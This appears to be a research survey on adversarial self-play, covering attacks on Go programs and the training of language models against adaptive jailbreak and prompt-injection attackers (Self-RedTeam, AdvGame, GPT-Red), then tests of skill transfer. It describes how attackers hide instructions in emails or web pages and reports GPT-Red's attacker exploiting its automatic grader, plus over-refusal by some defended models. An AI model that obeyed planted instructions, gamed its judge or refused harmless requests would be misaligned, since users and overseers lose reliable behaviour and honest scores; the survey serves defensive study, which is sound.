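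### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to anticipate new attacks by repeatedly training the victim and the attacker in turn. They started with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new victim.

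Given enough search, the victims learned to beat each attacker they had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. They also kept beating all the earlier attackers, probably because their training data still included games against them. But they rarely won 100% of games, even though the attackers played weakly. The defence also seems to have made the network somewhat weaker in general. The original KataGo network won 66% of games against the final defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

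After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a final attacker. It won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. They also trained two attackers without access to the victims from earlier rounds, which an outsider would also lack. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

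The following table gives the costs.

| Training | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Original KataGo network | 21,681 |
| Original cyclic attacker | 2,223 |
| Nine rounds of defence | 282 |
| First eight rounds of attack | 4,110 |
| Ninth round of attack | 1,005 |

Tseng and colleagues count the first four rows, a total of 28,296 GPU-days, as the compute used to train the final defender. The last attacker and its predecessors together used 26% as much. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5%. Exploiting the program therefore took much less compute than building one of equal strength. Within the nine rounds, however, the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defences. Some of the later attackers trained only briefly or made slow progress against weak settings of the victim, so the next victim had a poor opponent to learn from.

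### When the defender searches more

The defence did make attacks harder at high search. For one of the separately trained attackers, moving from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute, largely because each training game needed more compute. That attacker then stopped improving. By contrast, the original attacker had quickly learned to win at high search once it found its strategy against the undefended KataGo.

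There was no such benefit at low search. After 500 GPU-days, the same new attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker learned to exploit the undefended network.

A stalled attack is also weak evidence of safety. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether the stalled attackers would have done the same with more training. The 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the defended program still had a weakness at that level of search, whether or not the two stalled attackers could have found it.

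Extra search improves any Go program, so Tseng and colleagues also measured how much it helped against an ordinary opponent. They had each defended program play a copy of itself, increasing the program's search while keeping the copy's fixed. Each program needed more search to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome its copy.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, had blamed the weakness on the type of network. He reported that other programs trained in the same way also misjudged ring-shaped groups. All of them used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and this rule might fail when a large group forms a ring.

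For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on its own games for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits a move, it played at about the level of the best humans. A retuned cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

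Retuning the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer, and it started from an attacker that had already taken 2,223 GPU-days to train. The experiment shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones with the weakness, but it provides little evidence about how a transformer trained for as long as KataGo would do. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a network combining the convolutional and transformer designs was more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

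### What the defended networks had learned

The attackers from the nine rounds all used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat the others, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can make the right decisions virtually every time. The defended networks beat the versions they had trained on but lost to the next, because they had learned answers to particular attacks rather than the general rule that people use.

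Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that captures this failure. They call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard.

The weakness probably arose from narrow self-play. When a program plays only against itself, both sides misjudge ring-shaped groups in the same way, so neither learns to punish the other's mistake. This would also explain why programs with different networks share the weakness. But the tests included no program trained without similar self-play for comparison. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, which might discover such attacks during training and fix the weaknesses they exploit.

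After nine rounds of defence, the victims had lost many games to ring attacks, so self-play alone cannot explain why the weakness survived. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent the ring as a feature, even when their training includes many games that the ring decides. The victims' losses to small variations fit this conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the networks didn't learn the feature.

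A plausible reason is that the attackers varied too little. In the nine rounds, each attacker was a retuned version of the last, so a victim could do well by learning to recognise the few shapes it kept meeting. Facing many different rings might make the general rule easier to learn than a separate answer to each. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, but that would require a way to find attacks with far less computation. The Laser Tag results support this idea only modestly, since 80 opponents delayed the attackers without stopping them.

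A defender could also keep learning while under attack. In all these experiments, the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the victim and could query it without limit. If the victim changed in response, the attacker would also have to adapt to a changing opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's first official release to support transformers came in July 2026, and according to its public training log, the transformer networks are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. In late August the main training run began switching to them for self-play, and by mid-September training appeared to be going well. The strength ratings in the log come from games between KataGo networks, and the log contains no tests against newly trained attackers.

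In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after months of studying it. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He won that game with calm, territorial play. The match is therefore better evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength than about its resistance to attacks designed to exploit it.

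No one seems to have published a test that trained a new attacker against the networks of 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how exploitable they are. Transformers may have made KataGo harder to attack, but the 2024 experiment gives no reason to assume that they removed the weakness.

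## Training language models against attackers that adapt

A failure of a defended language model may mean that it helps with a crime, or that it obeys an instruction somebody planted in a web page. Some developers train the attacker and the defender in turn, as in the Go defences. Others let both sides learn in the same training run:

1. The attacker receives a goal or a plain request and writes an input for the defender.
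2. The defender answers.
3. A judge, often another language model, scores the exchange for both sides.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both sides, and the new versions play the next round.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, which they first released in 2025. A single network plays both attacker and defender, following different instructions in each role. The attacker rewrites a plain request, called a seed, that may be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the rewritten request. Each first writes out reasoning that the other doesn't see.

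A defender that received only harmful requests could win by refusing everything, so half the seeds are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless request. A model called WildGuard judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The attacker earns a further reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. A penalty keeps the network close to its starting point, much like the fixed reference in magnetic mirror descent.

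Sharing one network saves the memory that a second model would need. But the two roles update the same weights towards opposing goals, and Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the training signal separately for each role. Behaviour from one role can also appear in the other. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write the attack in 25% of sampled cases, which they attribute to that model's general tendency to refuse too much. Three Qwen models refused in about 0.1% of cases or fewer.

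### What the equilibrium theorem proves

In its simplest form, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\,[\,r(a,d)\,]$$

where the attacker's policy π<sub>A</sub> produces a prompt a, the defender's policy π<sub>D</sub> produces an answer d, and the judge's score r is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely:

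1. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as that, so the defender averages −1 at equilibrium.
3. A defender that refused every request would average at least 0.
4. The defender could therefore gain by changing its policy, so this was not an equilibrium.

The third step assumes that a refusal always counts as safe and scores 0, however unhelpful it is. If refusing a harmless request were penalized as heavily as giving an unsafe answer, refusing everything might not be an improvement, and this proof would fail. The proof also counts an answer as safe whenever the judge rates it safe.

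Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. The first step needs an attacker that can find the one bad prompt among all possible prompts. An attacker in training tries only a sample of them and may stop finding failures long before they are gone. The theorem also leaves out the penalty that keeps the network near its starting point, and such a penalty can make two players settle away from the equilibrium. When Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the game with its extra rules, it covers only attackers that obey them.

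This game is easier for the defender than rock-paper-scissors in one way, because the defender sees the attacker's prompt before it responds. If the defender could set its answer to each prompt separately, the same answers would be best against every attacker. A real network can't do this, because training it on some prompts changes its answers to others. In practice, an adaptive attacker helps by supplying better prompts to train on.

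### What self-play added to training on fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues measured that contribution by training Qwen2.5-14B in two separate ways, with self-play and with the same kind of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. For each model, the table gives the attack success rate on adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, and its win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions, as scored by another language model.

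| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, plus examples of ordinary answers | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus the same kind of examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

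Self-play alone cut the attack success rate to roughly half of what it was after training on fixed attacks. It also made the model much worse at ordinary conversation, as did training on fixed attacks. Adding examples of ordinary answers to the training fixed this but lost some of the safety gain. Private reasoning made little difference to how often this model answered harmless requests, but Llama 3.1 8B answered only 53% of them when trained without it.

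The comparison is not quite even, because self-play adds the attacker's prompts to the fixed ones. This makes 50% more training samples, and some of the gain may come from the extra training. Liu and colleagues found that it made training 44–48% longer on two smaller models. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training. On two other collections of jailbreaks, HarmBench and DAN, self-play had a much smaller advantage, if any, once both methods included the ordinary examples. On HarmBench, attacks on the 14B model succeeded 6.4% of the time after self-play and 8.4% after training on fixed attacks. On DAN, the rates were 10.6% and 10.4%. For the 7B model, training on fixed attacks did very slightly better on both.

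Liu and colleagues also tested the models against attackers that revise their attempts. The success rate of PAIR, which works with single messages, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% on the 14B model. An attacker that plans a conversation over several turns still succeeded on 33 of 50 goals (66%), down from 38 (76%). Self-RedTeam's own attacker writes one message at a time, so the defender had never been trained against a multi-turn attacker.

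### How attackers lose variety

An attacker that trains against a frozen defender tends to end up with one tactic, because training makes the tactic that works best more frequent until it crowds out the rest. In the same way, a learner facing an opponent that plays mostly rock ends up always playing paper. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each training method into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks when only the attacker trained, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

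They summarise the spread of tactics as 2<sup>H</sup>, where H is the entropy of the tactics in bits. This is the number of equally common tactics that would be just as varied, and it was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play. Self-play was still narrow for a list of 35 tactics, with three making up 82% of its attacks and five making up nearly all of them.

A defender that meets only a few tactics may learn to counter those without learning a more general defence, as the Go programs seem to have done with ring attacks. In self-play, the attacker's favourite tactic works less well as the defender improves, which pushes the attacker towards other tactics. This may not be enough to keep attacks varied in longer training, however. In the OpenAI work discussed below, the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack even though its single defender was learning too.

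### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both main features of Self-RedTeam. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate networks. They also reject the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety.

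In AdvGame, the attacker's aim depends on the seed. With a harmful seed, it tries to get the defender to comply, and with a harmless one, it tries to get the defender to deflect the request. Gibberish achieves neither. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the seed, and a judge throws out any that change its meaning.
2. The defender answers each remaining version twice.
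3. The judge picks the better of each pair of answers.
4. The judge then compares the two attacks, using the defender's better answer to each. The attacker thus practises against a slightly improved defender, an idea borrowed from optimistic methods.
5. Both networks learn from the judge's choices.

For the defender, the last step reduces the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

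Here x is the prompt, y<sup>+</sup> the preferred answer, y<sup>−</sup> the rejected answer, π the current model and π<sub>0</sub> the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π<sub>0</sub>. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the starting model. The attacker's loss has the same form, with pairs of attacks in place of pairs of answers.

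Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with a Self-RedTeam model released by its developers. This was in effect an outside test of Self-RedTeam, though by a group with a competing method. Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates. The first three rows use fixed prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the last three, the attacks adapt to the model under test.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
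|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Self-RedTeam's gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak persisted under a different judge, but its gain on DAN did not. Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2% on DAN, although the released model may differ from the one in their final paper. AdvGame did far better in every row except the last, GCG, which produces unreadable text. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so its defender was not trained against such attacks.

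AdvGame also used far more computation. Its training runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours, compared with 8 to 16 for a typical Self-RedTeam run. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, AdvGame made the defender much too cautious. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

Paulus and colleagues then changed one part of AdvGame at a time:

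| Version | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Attack success on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Attacker learns the format but not how to attack better | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| Current weights, not a running average, generate the training data | 49.5% | 19.9% |

Letting the attacker improve halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changed it on HarmBench. The judge and the averaging mattered more, so most of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam probably doesn't come from the adaptive attacker.

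### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes matter more as the defender improves. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a failure in 2% of the cases where the defender did nothing wrong. If half of 1,000 attacks really succeed, the attacker gets 500 rewards for real successes and 10 for the judge's errors. If only 1% succeed, it gets 10 for real successes and about 20 for errors, so about two thirds of its rewards reinforce fooling the judge. In practice the share could be higher, because the attacker learns which inputs the judge gets wrong.

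AdvGame's third version seems to have suffered from this. During training, scores from the judge that rated answers one at a time looked better for both sides than scores from the pairwise judge, but the finished model was less safe on the benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because it is easier to rank two answers reliably than to score one. They don't claim that pairwise judging is always better, since a well-designed scoring judge might do as well.

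Liu and colleagues looked for the same problem in Self-RedTeam, whose training judge also scored some of its tests. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge from another developer and tested it with the original judge. The retrained model beat the first version on 8 of 11 safety measures, which would be surprising if the first version had only learned to score well with its own judge. The tests with adaptive attackers also used other judges. The gains are therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact of the training judge, but AdvGame's test on DAN shows that their size can depend on which judge scores them.

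### One attacker and many defenders

The largest published experiment of this kind is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. It deals mainly with prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions it should not. In the direct form, a user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.

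*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) trains one attacker alongside a varied set of defenders. At the start of each episode, the attacker learns its goal and which small part of the defender's surroundings it may change, such as one search result. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them, so it also adapts within the episode, but only its final attempt counts. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that this attempt breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. The defender must both resist the attack and finish its original task, so it cannot win by stopping work.

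Wallace and colleagues tested parts of this method in smaller runs on direct prompt injection:

- **Frozen attackers:** They trained defenders against an attacker that never learned, against the same attacker with permission to try out drafts, and against one that learned through self-play. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.
- **Old and new versions:** They paired attackers and defenders saved at different points of one run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender, old or new. There was little sign of the forgetting seen in AlphaStar's pure self-play.
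- **Training only the attacker:** The attacker became good mainly against the defender it had trained with and did worse against others. It was also more likely to narrow to a few tactics.

With a single defender, attackers often narrowed their range of attacks, even when both sides were learning. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness, as a population of past opponents does in games. To test whether it had done so, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. Many worked less well against the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. Some drop would be likely anyway, because the replayed attacks were ones that had already succeeded against their original targets.

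The full training run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The finished attacker found working attacks in more scenarios than people had in a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender in both cases. Wallace and colleagues say that people might still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

The attacker also learned to exploit the grading. Some of its attacks were requests for which the instructions were ambiguous, so the automatic check recorded a failure even though the defender had done nothing clearly wrong. Wallace and colleagues describe these as common tricks of their attackers, and say that errors in labels and rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible for any model.

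### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It had done something similar before on a smaller scale. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. OpenAI had also included attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in its models' training since GPT-5.2.

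Wallace and colleagues describe adding a set of GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training, but they don't describe GPT-Red continuing to learn in response. The method used for GPT-5.6 itself may therefore have been closer to training on fixed attacks, although a much stronger attacker had produced them.

They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out from training one dataset from each type of task, and all tasks in which the model works as a programming agent. GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender rose above 50% on every one of these tests, with a high of 89%. The training therefore carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but the model may still have failed almost half the time on the hardest test.

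In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked each of OpenAI's recent models in scenarios modelled on the 2025 competition. It could query the model and revise its attacks as usual. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. That rate is an average over attempts, and a persistent attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, since successful attacks tend to concentrate in a few weak scenarios.

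GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which had itself trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The exercise is therefore like testing a defended KataGo only against the attackers it had trained on. Wallace and colleagues report no new round of attacker training against GPT-5.6, so the 4% is weak evidence of how the model would do against an attacker that had trained against it.

Wallace and colleagues did run two kinds of test with attacks from outside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, after a human check overturned one failure marked by the grader. But people wrote those attacks against older models. For direct prompt injection, they used six benchmarks, five made from their own attackers' work and one from an online game in which people attack and defend. GPT-5.6 did substantially better than GPT-5.1 on all six, and its rate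 of successful defense against one kind of attack rose from 5.2% to 95.9%. Several generations of models lie between the two, so GPT-Red can't account for all of the improvement. The Hacker News (2026), citing OpenAI, reports a smaller improvement over a more recent model. GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a direct prompt-injection benchmark.

All these figures for GPT-5.6 come from its developer, OpenAI, which keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outsiders can't repeat the tests that depend on it. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that external testers took part in other safety testing. It also reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to help with many kinds of harmful request. GPT-Red was trained less on such jailbreaks than on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say the same of attacks that use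 images or extend over several turns. Multi-turn attacks were also Self-RedTeam's weak point.

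## Whether skills transfer to new opponents and new tasks

The defended Go programs beat the attackers they had trained on and then lost to new ones, so their results in training overstated what they had learned. A claim that a learner has acquired a general skill needs a harder test. Researchers use five kinds:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Games against the training opponents | The learner can answer those opponents | Whether it can answer any others |
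| Games against earlier and later versions of them | It still has its old answers, and they work on newer versions | Weaknesses that all the versions share |
| Games against held-out opponents | Its skill extends to that set of opponents | Unusual opponents outside the set |
| Games against an attacker trained to beat it | One determined search found no weakness | Whether a longer or different search would find one |
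| Tasks outside the game | Training improved something of wider use | How well it plays against any opponent |

The first four tests are ordered by how hard they are to pass with memorised answers. The fifth tests a separate claim, because a model could get better at mathematics by playing poker and still lose to a new poker opponent.

In self-play, the win rate during training is almost useless as a measure of progress because the opponent improves along with the learner. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by self-play on simple games. The model won 52.3% of games against a version 16 steps older near the start of training, 51.7% after 128 steps and 50.9% after 384. If each version beat the one 16 steps older in 51.7% of games, and these advantages added up as Elo ratings do, the version at step 384 would beat the original in about 84% of games. But the same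 win rates could also occur if the model cycled through strategies that each beat the previous one, without any overall progress.

Held-out opponents can reveal such a circle, but they may miss a rare weakness. Suppose one in a thousand possible opponents always beats a program. A random sample of 317 opponents has a 73% chance of including none of them, whereas an attacker trained against the program searches for that kind of play. Situations can be held out too. Samvelyan tested laser tag and car racing agents against agents trained by other methods, on human-designed levels and Formula 1 tracks that were absent from training. For a football program, he instead searched for ball positions from which the program did much worse than a reference policy would.

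Passing the attacker test does not guarantee high scores against weak opponents, as equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors shows.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known example of skills that emerge from competition. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play to train two teams of simulated agents in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earned a point when the seekers could see none of them and lost a point when any hider was visible. The seekers' rewards were the opposite, and no reward depended on touching an object. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

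| Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to get into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Moving the ramps away and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing onto a box and riding it to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

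The opponent's changes mattered here, because a seeker has no use for a ramp until a hider builds a fort. The surroundings also mattered, since fewer strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the rooms and objects less between episodes. Riding a box also depends on a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent move itself while standing on a box it is holding.

Rewards did not reliably track this progress. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues also point out that a rising Elo rating doesn't show whether a player has learned something new or only refined an old skill.

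They therefore tested the agents on five other tasks in the same simulated world, resetting the network's last layer and training the network further. They compared the results with those of a network trained from scratch and one that had first learned to explore by earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| New task | Result after hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
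| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes after they disappear behind a wall | Slightly worse than after exploration |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower learning |

The shelter result is surprising because the hiders had practised building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled for further training to reuse, and that the better results came from learned features that represent the scene. Tests of networks saved at different stages fit this explanation. Memory improved during hide-and-seek training, but performance at moving objects was unrelated to how far the agents had progressed through the six strategies. The comparisons used only three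 random seeds, or six for the marked sites.

### Programs that compete for a computer's memory

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured how well training against changing opponents carries over to held-out ones. They used Core War, a game from 1984 in which short programs share one memory and try to make each other crash. Their method is close to fictitious play and PSRO:

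1. Start with a single program.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify candidates to compete against the earlier winners, all in the same battle.
3. Keep the best candidate of each behavioural type, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.
4. Freeze the overall winner, add it to the opponents and start the next round.

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. But each program beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most were specialized to one opponent.

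In the longer experiment, Kumar and colleagues started 96 independent runs from different human-written programs. They defined a program's generality as the share of 317 human-written programs that it beats or ties in one-to-one battles. Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each new program faced only the previous round's winner. Runs in which new programs faced up to ten past winners had 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than runs in which they faced only one.

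To test whether the runs were converging, Kumar and colleagues compared the programs' behaviour and code. They represented a program's behaviour by its scores against the human programs, and its code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text. Over the rounds, programs from different runs became more alike in behaviour while their code remained as varied as before, so they seem to use similar strategies implemented in different ways.

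However, the convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the convergence may also result from better play alone. Two programs that each beat 90% of the same opponents must have the same result against at least 80% of them, whereas two that each beat half can differ in every result.

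The strongest programs tended to start many parallel threads, which looks like a general strategy. An opponent has to stop every thread to win, so this protects a program against many kinds of attack, unlike a trick aimed at one opponent's code.

In the experiment, a run of many rounds involves more search than the single-round baseline, which may explain part of the gain in generality. The 317 human programs were not written to beat the evolved ones, so they test how well the evolved programs do against a range of opponents, but not how easily an opponent designed to exploit them could win.

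### Whether game-playing improves reasoning

Language models allow a wider test of transfer, because a model that plays a game can also answer questions in mathematics and science. SPIRAL trains one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, but its reward depends only on the game's result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

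Since one side of a game may have an advantage, SPIRAL keeps a running average b of past results for each game and role. It then adjusts the model in proportion to

$$A=R-b,\qquad b\leftarrow 0.95\,b+0.05\,R$$

where R is the latest result. A win thus counts for more in a role that usually loses. Without these separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

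Liu and colleagues compared self-play with supervised training on 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, none of which involves the games.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating the larger model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
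| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better for every model, but the large gains were all in base models, which have had no separate training to follow instructions. The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, improved by only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the base models' gain may therefore come from picking up the habit of working through a problem and stating an answer in the required form.

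In the games too, an instruction-tuned model with no game training did almost as well as the model trained by self-play. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smaller Qwen base model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games, while random moves won 24.5%. The base model also won only 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, a held-out game that depends heavily on luck, which suggests that it often failed to make a legal move. Training on all three games raised this to 99.8%, but the instruction-tuned model already won 97.6%. Over six games, the average win rates were 18.7% for the base model, 57.6% for the instruction-tuned model and 59.5% after self-play.

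Results also depend on the held-out opponent. A model that trained only on the trading game won 98.6% of Pig Dice games against Gemini, but 1.1% against the models that had trained on tic-tac-toe or poker. Changing a familiar game can also lower a model's win rate. The model trained on all three games won 54.3% of its games on the normal tic-tac-toe board and 27.3% on a five-by-five board, still well above the base model's 5.5%.

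Liu and colleagues looked for signs of transfer by using GPT-4.1 to identify patterns in the model's written reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games and 28% of mathematics solutions. These shared habits are consistent with transfer, but they don't show that the model learned them from the games, since other training that rewards correct answers might encourage the same habits.

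### What the frozen opponents in SPIRAL show

Liu and colleagues also trained models against three frozen opponents to test whether the opponent has to improve. Performance collapsed when the opponent played random moves. Training against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite worked better at first, but progress levelled off and the final gains were smaller than with self-play.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner came to exploit the frozen models' fixed habits. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, but ordinary improvement would also raise the win rate. The frozen opponent also differed from self-play in strength, not only in its failure to adapt. If a learner loses every game, its reward R is always −1, the baseline b approaches −1, and the advantage A approaches 0, so it gets almost no information about which moves were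 better. In self-play it can win about half its games from the start, so it has more to learn from. The lower benchmark scores after training against Gemini could therefore reflect either exploitation of fixed habits or a weak learning signal from early losses.

Training on several games instead of one added little to SPIRAL's result. The smaller Qwen model scored 43.4 on the eight benchmarks after training on poker alone and 44.5 after training on all three games. *Stratagem* (2026), a later method for self-play on games, reports a broader benefit, with the best scores on six of nine benchmarks when training used several games.

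### GameSmith's 336 game variants

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated several of these causes. Their system has GPT-5 invent games within fixed code that controls the rewards and hidden information. A second model then writes each game again from its description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions produce different outcomes. The system added 26 games to SPIRAL's three. The full set has 336 variants, of which 163 change a game's rules or size and 173 change only how the text presents it.

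Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning and moves as that larger model plays against itself. It then plays against its own current version and learns from the results. Li and colleagues tested the models on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The averages for Qwen3-4B-Base were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
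| None beyond the original | 45.5 |
| Imitating moves without the reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating answers to reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating play in GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's running averages | 62.7 |
| The same, then self-play with GameSmith's own method | 64.9 |

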